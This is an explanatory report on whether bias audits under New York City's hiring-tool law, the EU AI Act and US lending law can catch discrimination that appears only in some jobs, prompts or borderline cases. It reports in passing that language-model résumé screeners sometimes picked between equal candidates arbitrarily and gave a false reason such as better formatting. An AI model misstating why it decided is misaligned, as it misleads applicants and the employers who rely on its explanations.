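# Whether legal bias audits of AI can detect context-dependent discrimination

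## What do bias audits measure, and what is context-dependent discrimination?

A bias audit checks whether a decision-making tool treats groups of people differently or produces different results for them. Employers use such tools to sort job applications, and lenders use them to judge borrowers. Some are statistical models built for a single task. Others run on large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, which take a written instruction (the prompt) and return an answer. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the European Union's AI Act and US fair lending law all lead companies to test for bias, but in different ways.

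Context-dependent discrimination is unequal treatment or results by group that appear in some conditions of use and not in others. A hiring tool might recommend Black and White applicants at similar rates across a thousand vacancies overall but at very different rates in fifty of them, or it might treat two names alike until an employer rewrites the prompt. A tool can therefore pass a test and still discriminate in conditions the test did not cover.

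### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant for being Black. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a group and lacks an adequate justification. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) describes the standard example, the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company failed to show that a diploma was relevant to the job. A screening tool that marked applicants down for gaps in employment would also raise a question of disparate impact if women had more of those gaps than men.

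A disparate impact case therefore has several steps, and an audit statistic is relevant only to the first, which concerns the size of the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job. Even a good defence can fail if the employer has refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that would meet the same need with a smaller gap. Credit lawyers call this doctrine the effects test.

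### Putting a number on a gap

The basic quantity in a bias audit is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a tool recommends or passes. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines behind the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But disparate impact itself remains in the Civil Rights Act, as the agency's former chair Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

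Suppose that a tool recommends 120 of 200 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. The gap could still be luck, so auditors often test for statistical significance as well. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this formula:

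$$z=\frac{B-W}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\,(1/n_B+1/n_W)}}$$

Here $B$ and $W$ are the selection rates of the Black and White applicants, $n_B$ and $n_W$ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and $p$ is the selection rate of both groups together, 165/300 = 0.55. The result is about −2.5. If the tool did not tend to favour either group, a value further from zero than 1.96 would occur less than one time in twenty, so this gap counts as statistically significant.

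If the example were a fifth of its size, with 24 of 40 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants recommended, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but *z* would be only about −1.1, and chance could easily explain the gap. Anyone who looks for discrimination job by job runs into this problem, because splitting the data by job leaves fewer people in each comparison.

Large pools have the opposite weakness. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications scored by the hiring-software vendor pymetrics. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. In a pool this large, a difference of nearly six points is not due to chance, yet the impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80.

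### Outcome audits, paired tests and benchmark tests

The pymetrics calculation is an outcome audit, a comparison of a tool's real or recorded results across groups. The analyst needs to know who applied, what the tool recommended and which group each person belongs to. Data on group membership is often missing, and only 40% of the pymetrics applicants had stated their race. An outcome audit is valuable because it covers what happened to real people under the settings that employers used, but it reveals little about cause. If a tool recommends fewer Black applicants, it may be responding to race or to some stand-in for race, or the groups may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for. Outcome audits still suit disparate impact law, because a disparate impact case begins with a gap between groups, whatever caused it.

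Paired tests examine cause more directly. A tester submits applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, usually a name, and compares the decisions. Salinas and colleagues trace the method to the civil rights movement, when pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike but differed in a trait such as race sought the same jobs or homes.

Economists later used fictitious résumés instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent them in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used the same design on a larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 very large US companies. They reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered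 the chance of hearing back from an employer by 2.1 percentage points.

The design is easy to apply to software. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings and asked each model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no. Only pairs in which the two profiles got different answers provide information about bias. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the profile with the White name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the profile with the Black name did in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The direction of discrimination varied across models. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points.

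A paired tester needs only access to the tool and a stock of believable applications, not records of real applicants. Because only the name differs within a pair, a consistent gap must come from the name. Salinas and colleagues argue that such a test strictly measures the effect of names rather than race, so a gap may be evidence of disparate impact but does not by itself prove disparate treatment. They add that some legal scholars disagree. The result also applies only to the jobs, prompts and names that the tester chose, and does not show how the tool treats others.

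A benchmark test is further from any real decision. Researchers use a fixed set of questions or short scenarios to score a model for bias outside any deployment. BBQ, one of the best-known benchmarks, is part of the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of language-model tests built around the EU AI Act. A BBQ item might mention a grandfather and a grandson trying to order a taxi by phone, and then ask which of them was struggling with the technology. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so any answer except "unknown" counts as bias. The clarified version adds that information, and a wrong answer counts as bias.

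Benchmarks are easy to repeat and need no applicants. They can show that a model relies on a stereotype when it lacks information, but not that the stereotype would change who gets an interview. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, observes that BBQ and similar benchmarks mostly measure stereotyped attitudes, while the harm in hiring and lending comes from how a model allocates opportunities and money.

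The three legal regimes rely on these tests to different degrees. New York City's rules centre on impact ratios, so an audit there is an outcome audit. The EU AI Act prescribes no single statistic, which leaves room for benchmarks such as those in COMPL-AI. In US lending, the evidence has come largely from lenders' own decisions. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* that lenders collect data on protected traits for later analysis but are not allowed to use it when making decisions. An outcome audit can miss a gap if it pools results, and a paired test run with one prompt will miss a gap that appears only with another prompt. A model with a perfect benchmark score may never have been tested on a job application.

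### Jobs, prompts and signals of identity

In its simplest form, context-dependent discrimination varies by job or employer. Bommasani and colleagues offer the analogy of a vendor whose tools recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the totals for men and women could still match. Their own data contain a milder case. The overall ratio was 0.90, but in about 11% of positions the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant. They also cite the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment on human employers, which found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

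A language model's bias can depend as much on the wording and set-up of the prompt as on the job. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took models that showed almost no bias in a simple hiring test and added ordinary details to the prompt, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how models rate candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acting as recruiters scored candidates of every racial group lower when the advertisement used culturally coded rather than inclusive wording. Under the inclusive wording, they recommended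 White candidates less than others.

Set-up also includes how obvious the test is. Lukk had 14 models divide money among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models mostly split the money equally. When the requests also told different stories, so that no single prompt looked like a bias test, the racial gaps were three to four times larger, though still small. A disguised test is a paired test made less obvious in this way.

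The identity signal is anything in an application that suggests a protected trait. Most paired tests use names, but a dialect or a college can carry the same information. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on texts in African American Vernacular English and in standard American English. All 19 rated the writers of the African American Vernacular English texts as less hireable, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. This pattern was far more uniform than the one the paper found with names. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and instead added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly White ones. The bias returned, so an employer who deletes names before screening may still leave signals of race in the application.

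### Borderline applicants

The psychologists John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner developed the theory of aversive racism, which holds that many White Americans sincerely believe in equality but also have negative feelings about Black people, often without knowing it. According to Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues (2008), such people avoid discriminating when the right decision is obvious, as with an outstanding or hopeless candidate, because the discrimination would be obvious too. But they may discriminate when the right decision is unclear and they can attribute their choice to something other than race.

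In *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, Dovidio and Gaertner (2000) tested the idea on 194 White students at one US college, some in 1988–89 and the rest in 1998–99. Each student read interview excerpts from one applicant for a job as a peer counsellor and decided whether to recommend him. The applicant's qualifications were strong, weak or ambiguous, and his list of activities indicated whether he was Black or White. The difference between the strong and ambiguous versions was small. When asked about a pregnant student who came to him, the strong applicant said he would explain her options and offer the health centre's number, while the ambiguous one said he would only ask whether she wanted the number.

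Students recommended 91% of the strong Black applicants and 85% of the strong White ones. For weak applicants, the figures were 13% and 6%, and neither difference was significant. For ambiguous applicants, they recommended 45% of the Black applicants and 76% of the White ones. The students had rated the qualifications of Black and White applicants about equally, but they weighed those qualifications differently by race when deciding whom to recommend.

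Averaged over the three levels, the students recommended about 50% of Black applicants and 56% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.89. An auditor who pooled their decisions would have passed them, although the ratio among ambiguous applicants was 0.59. Only 66 students judged the ambiguous applicant, and no real job was at stake. With groups of about 30, the experiment could also have missed a moderate gap among strong or weak applicants. Still, the pattern was similar in both cohorts, even though the later students expressed less prejudice.

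*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that language models trained with human feedback described African Americans very favorably when race was explicit, but attached negative traits to their dialect when it was not. The researchers link this contradiction to Dovidio and Gaertner's work on people, but a model has no self-image to protect, so the human explanation may not apply. A simpler mechanism might explain larger gaps in borderline cases. If the pass mark is 60 and a certain name lowers a score by two points, only applicants who would have scored between 60 and 62 fail because of it. Any biased scorer will therefore show its largest yes-or-no gap near the cut-off, so it is more informative to test whether the penalty itself grows there.

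In the closest test, Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications in which they varied the applicant's race and credit score. With GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap between White and Black applicants was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. The gap in recommended interest rates also grew, from 0.35 to 0.47 percentage points. Interest rates have no cut-off, so the approval cut-off alone cannot explain the result. The result only partly matches the human finding, because the gap grew as the loans became riskier rather than peaking in the uncertain middle, and it never disappeared for the safest loans.

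Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found no such disparity when they gave Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, with no significant gap at any level of credit score. The two experiments used different models, and Bowen and colleagues stated race outright in their main test instead of signaling it through names, so the results do not flatly contradict each other.

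The closest test of hiring models compares equally qualified candidates. When *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models such pairs, most chose one candidate arbitrarily more than 10% of the time, sometimes giving a false reason such as better formatting. They chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. Nobody seems to have tested a hiring model with Dovidio and Gaertner's three levels of qualification. Until someone does, their finding is a good reason to include borderline applicants in audits, but weak evidence of how models will treat them.

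## What does New York City's hiring-tool law make auditors calculate?

Of the three regimes, New York City's specifies the calculations most exactly. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools without a yearly bias audit. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an archived copy of the statute, defines the audit only as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that tests the tool for disparate impact. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the formulas in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* in April 2023.

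### Which tools the law covers

The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only when an employer uses that output to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, in the city. It would appear to cover a language model that reads a résumé and outputs yes or no on whether to interview the applicant, but not a program that only transcribes interviews. It would also appear to exclude a filter whose criteria and weights people set entirely by hand, because the rule requires a computer to have helped choose them. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the law also does not cover tools that invite people to apply or that scan a bank of résumés.

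The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The rule defines this phrase narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and a work sample 20%. The law doesn't apply because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. It would apply if the employer moved five points from the interview to the score.

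Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar applicants and have different legal duties to them, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. Each employer decides whether the law applies to its use of the model, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision. The law places no duties on the vendor that built the tool. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a vendor may refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

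### Who audits, and what the public sees

A covered tool must have been audited within the past year. The auditor cannot have been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for, or have a significant financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them. They may ask for an alternative process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide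 one.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the categories that large employers already report to the EEOC. These categories do not include age or disability. Auditors may go beyond the required calculations, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that nearly every published audit covered only the categories that the law requires.

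### Tools that select

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios separately for each set of categories. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrates this with an imaginary résumé screener. The tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.98. It selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for a ratio of 0.84. Combining sex with race and ethnicity gives 14 groups. The lowest ratio among them, 0.79, compares Native American or Alaska Native women (7 of 17 selected) with White men, the group with the highest selection rate (215 of 412).

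Only the last of these ratios is below four-fifths, yet it is the weakest evidence of a real gap. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The significance formula from the previous section gives a *z* of about −0.9 for their gap with White men, which is well within the range of chance. For Black and White applicants, whose ratio of 0.84 looks acceptable, *z* is about −2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader who knows only the four-fifths rule would therefore worry about the wrong result, and the city's rule does not require auditors to calculate *z*.

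The rule lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and rate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, an account by the audit company Eticas of building software for Local Law 144, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) argue that the law systematically excludes some groups. They use census figures to show that Native American and Pacific Islander residents fall far below 2% of the city's population, and that multiracial men and multiracial women, counted separately, also fall below it. Their claim is too strong, because the exclusion is optional and the raw figures remain public. But a group that is below 2% of the data in every yearly audit may never get an impact ratio, even if the same tool rejects its members year after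 year.

### Tools that score

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate.

The department's example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". About 54% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The gap is much wider when sex is combined with race or ethnicity. Of the 12 Asian women, 25% score above the median, against 75% of the 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Neither the statute nor the rule sets a minimum ratio, so an employer that published these results would have met its duty under Local Law 144 and could keep using the tool. Applicants could still sue under other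 discrimination laws, which the statute leaves intact.

A more serious problem is that few employers set their cutoff at the median. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, both have bell-shaped score distributions with a median of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so B's scores are clustered more tightly around the middle. Half of each group scores above the median, so the auditor reports a ratio of 1.00.

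Now let the employer interview only applicants who score above 1.28, a cut-off that 10% of group A clears. For group B the same cut-off is 1.28/0.8 = 1.60 standard deviations above the median, and only 5.5% of B clears it. The impact ratio where the employer actually makes its decision is 0.55. The gap depends on how selective the employer is:

| Share of A above the cut-off | Share of B above the cut-off | Impact ratio for B |
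|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.18% | 0.18 |

At cut-offs below the median, the advantage switches to B, though the ratios stay closer to 1. A's advantage at higher cut-offs need not be unlawful, since A may contain more outstanding candidates. But disparate impact cases begin with gaps like this, and the audit would report perfect equality.

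Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144* while the rule was still a draft, and tested it on real data. They work for Holistic AI, a company that performs these audits. They obtained the scores that ten models from a recruitment company had given to 77,460 candidates. The company passed candidates who scored above 50 out of 100, so the researchers could compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at the true cut-off. They made 20 such comparisons across sex and ethnicity. In four, only one of the two ratios put a group below four-fifths, and in three of those it was the ratio at the true cut-off, so the median rule missed the problem.

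The details make this result less striking. In one of the three cases, the ratio for Black candidates barely changed, from 0.80 at the median to 0.79 at the cut-off. In another, the ratio for candidates of two or more races fell from 0.85 to 0.75, but the median rule had already flagged the same model for Black candidates. Only the remaining case was a clear miss. Every ethnic group had a ratio above 0.84 at the median, but candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.78 at the cut-off. In the fourth disagreement, the median rule flagged a gap that was small at the true cut-off. However, this company's cut-off was near the middle of the scale, and the theoretical example suggests that the median rule does worst when an employer accepts only a few candidates.

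The median rule provides a common standard for a scoring tool that a vendor may sell to hundreds of employers with different cut-offs. It is also better than the city's first proposal, which compared average scores. In the model with the 0.75 ratio, the average score of Black candidates was 84% of the highest group's average, which would have looked acceptable, but their ratio at the median was 0.72.

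### Whose data goes in

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. An auditor may pool records from many employers, but an employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. An audit may use test data, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical, when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule does not specify how much historical data that requires. In the department's examples, an employment agency with six months of records may use test data, but an employer with three years of statistically significant data may not.

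The best argument for the law is its preference for real records, which cover jobs, prompts and identity signals that the designer of a paired test might not think to include. If a tool marks down applicants who write in a dialect, their group's selection rate falls even if nobody knows why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who criticise the law but welcome it as a first step, also note that auditors can calculate an impact ratio for a system in live use, because they do not need to know which applicants would have been good at the job.

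The rule lets auditors combine results across jobs, employers, prompts and levels of qualification, without calculating a separate ratio for each. The overall ratio can therefore be acceptable even when there are gaps in individual positions, as there were at pymetrics, or among borderline applicants. The scoring rate doesn't solve this problem, because it measures gaps at the median, while borderline applicants are those near the employer's own cut-off.

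Pooling over time is also a problem, because an employer that rewrites its prompt a month after an audit can rely for eleven more months on results from the old prompt. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that vendors update their tools continuously, while the law is written as if a system stays the same for a year and gives no guidance on which changes require a new audit. The rule also doesn't limit the age of the records or require them to come from New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the applicants in some published audits were from elsewhere, based on the mix of groups.

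Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule does not settle whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Two auditors could therefore follow the rule at the same employer and measure different things.

### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with 11 employers posting both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

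These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that the researchers could find may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied when the team wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance in retail or warehouse hiring could be quite different.

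The published results were mostly favourable. Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct, and these contained 386 impact ratios, nine of which were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not say whether this reflected fair tools or selective publication. An employer with a bad result has reason to decide that its tool is not covered by the law, because a low ratio on its website could help someone suing it. If many employers reason this way, favourable results are overrepresented in the published audits.

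Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection, 44 reports containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to. A full audit of a tool that selects people can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such audits would contain at least one ratio that low. Some of the low ratios will be noise from tiny groups, as in the department's example, but it is hard to tell how many because the law doesn't require a significance test.

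Readers can also learn little about context from the published audits in the collection. In 62% of them, the researchers could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may have been proper, since the rule allows pooling, but a job seeker at any one of these companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company. Some reports gave results at several cut-offs, which the law does not require, and in some of those the selection rates changed with the cut-off.

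About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the rest were unclear about which they used. In at least one report, the test data was worthless because the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will put about half of every group above the median, whatever the real tool does, so a tool can hardly fail such an audit. Another report used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

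Missing information about applicants affected far more audits. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown outnumbered the known. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s$ of a group's $n$ known members, and $x$ other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate must satisfy

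$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. In the department's résumé example, 250 people were of unknown sex or race, so the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 = 27% to 420/640 = 66%. Relative to the White rate of 52%, the ratio reported as 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

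On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. This is still an estimate of how many ratios could have been below 0.8, and does not show that 28% were. But it means that many of the published ratios above 0.8 are less reassuring than they seem.

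### Enforcement

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year. They add that a discrimination suit could cost much more, so a cautious employer may prefer the risk of a fine to publishing evidence against itself.

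The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report, 2024-N-6, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied on complaints, and it received only two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

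The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which itself performs Local Law 144 audits. They explain that the 32 names came from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union on companies that had published audits. The sample therefore left out every employer that had posted nothing, and the problems turned up among companies that had at least tried to comply. The Comptroller's staff were checking compliance with the audit rules, not testing whether the tools discriminated.

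The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office when reviewing audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. An employer that wrongly decides its tool is outside the law therefore still has little reason to expect an investigation.

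Enforcement may be getting stronger. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described "enforcement gaps" under the law, but by then the department had a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division that can handle data-based investigations. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

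## What bias testing does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires companies to manage risks, examine their data and monitor their systems in use, but it does not tell them how to measure bias, whereas New York City's law specifies a calculation and regulates little else. The European Union amended the 2024 Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the current text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main duties for hiring and credit tools to 2 December 2027, so no company has to carry them out yet.

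### Which systems count as high-risk

Nearly all the bias duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III's list of sensitive uses includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. It also includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, unless their purpose is to detect fraud.

The criteria for extending the list help explain these choices. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider whether people can opt out of the result, how much power the deployer has over them, and how reversible the harm is. Job applicants and borrowers can rarely opt out, and may never learn why a company turned them down.

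Article 6(3) lets a provider claim that a system on the list is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task, or improving work a person has already finished. A program that converts résumés to a common format could qualify.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as their work performance or economic situation. Ranking applicants or scoring borrowers would almost always meet that definition. A tool that only summarises résumés for a recruiter is a harder case, because its provider might call the task preparatory, yet the summaries could leave out different things for different candidates.

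The provider makes this decision, but it must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry. An employer in New York doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the city's law does not apply, so the EU's exemption is easier to scrutinise. The Commission was due to explain the classification rules by February 2026, but it published draft guidelines on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

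### Testing before sale

If a vendor sells a résumé screener built on a language model, Article 9 requires the vendor to identify the screener's known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination. The vendor must then reduce those risks until it judges what remains acceptable. Before the sale, it must test the screener against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance.

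This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a bias test. But the vendor chooses the metric and the threshold, and the article does not expressly require it to compare groups. If the vendor chose an overall impact ratio of at least 0.8, a tool like the one at pymetrics would pass despite its gaps in individual positions.

The vendor's own documents largely determine how many conditions it must consider. The risk analysis covers the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the context and conditions of use that the vendor describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises its screener for any job must therefore consider many more conditions than one that limits it to warehouse work in a single country.

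The analysis must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a vendor cannot escape responsibility just by forbidding employers to change the prompt. Karvonen and Marks have already shown that ordinary details in a prompt can produce large gaps, so that risk is hard to call unforeseeable. The initial analysis does not have to cover conditions that nobody could reasonably have predicted. An employer that departs far enough from the intended purpose, for example by turning a general chatbot into a résumé screener, can itself become the provider and take on these duties.

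### Examining data and accuracy

Under Article 10, a provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must sufficiently represent the people on whom employers will use the system. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A provider that trained and tested its screener only on applications for French office jobs would struggle to justify selling it for warehouse jobs in Poland.

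This is the Act's most direct recognition of context, but it requires examining data, not decisions. Karvonen and Marks gave the same models a simple prompt and a realistic one, so nobody could have found the difference in bias by examining the training data alone. A tester could have found it with a set of test applications, but only by running them with both prompts. Article 10 may lead a vendor to run such tests, but only with prompts it expects employers to use.

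Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the vendor must declare that level in its instructions. Overall accuracy can hide a gap between groups. If 900 men and 100 women apply, and the screener judges 95% of the men correctly but only 70% of the women, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. Article 13 requires the instructions to give separate performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate".

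Systems must also perform consistently and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings. A screener that shows a racial gap when an employer rewords the prompt arguably fails this requirement. But the article concerns accuracy and robustness, and it is unclear whether authorities would apply it to unequal treatment.

Article 15 also requires the vendor to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops that strengthen bias, even if they arise in conditions that it did not foresee. For example, the screener might recommend too few women, which leads employers to interview too few. If the vendor then retrains the screener on the list of people interviewed, each round would strengthen the bias. But the rule applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale, so it excludes a language model that stays fixed while employers change their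 prompts.

### Monitoring by employers and lenders

The employer knows which jobs it is filling and which prompt it is using, so it is well placed to notice a problem the vendor missed. Article 26 requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and appoint a competent person to oversee it. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system may endanger fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authorities.

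These duties apply under the actual conditions of use, but they do not include comparing selection rates. The employer monitors the system "on the basis of the instructions", so if the vendor's instructions do not recommend checks by job or by prompt, the employer may not make any. A single rejection is also unlikely to look suspicious. This kind of discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants and knows which groups they belong to.

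An employer that controls the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for a job with few applicants, where chance could easily explain even a large gap between groups. Under a separate rule, banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

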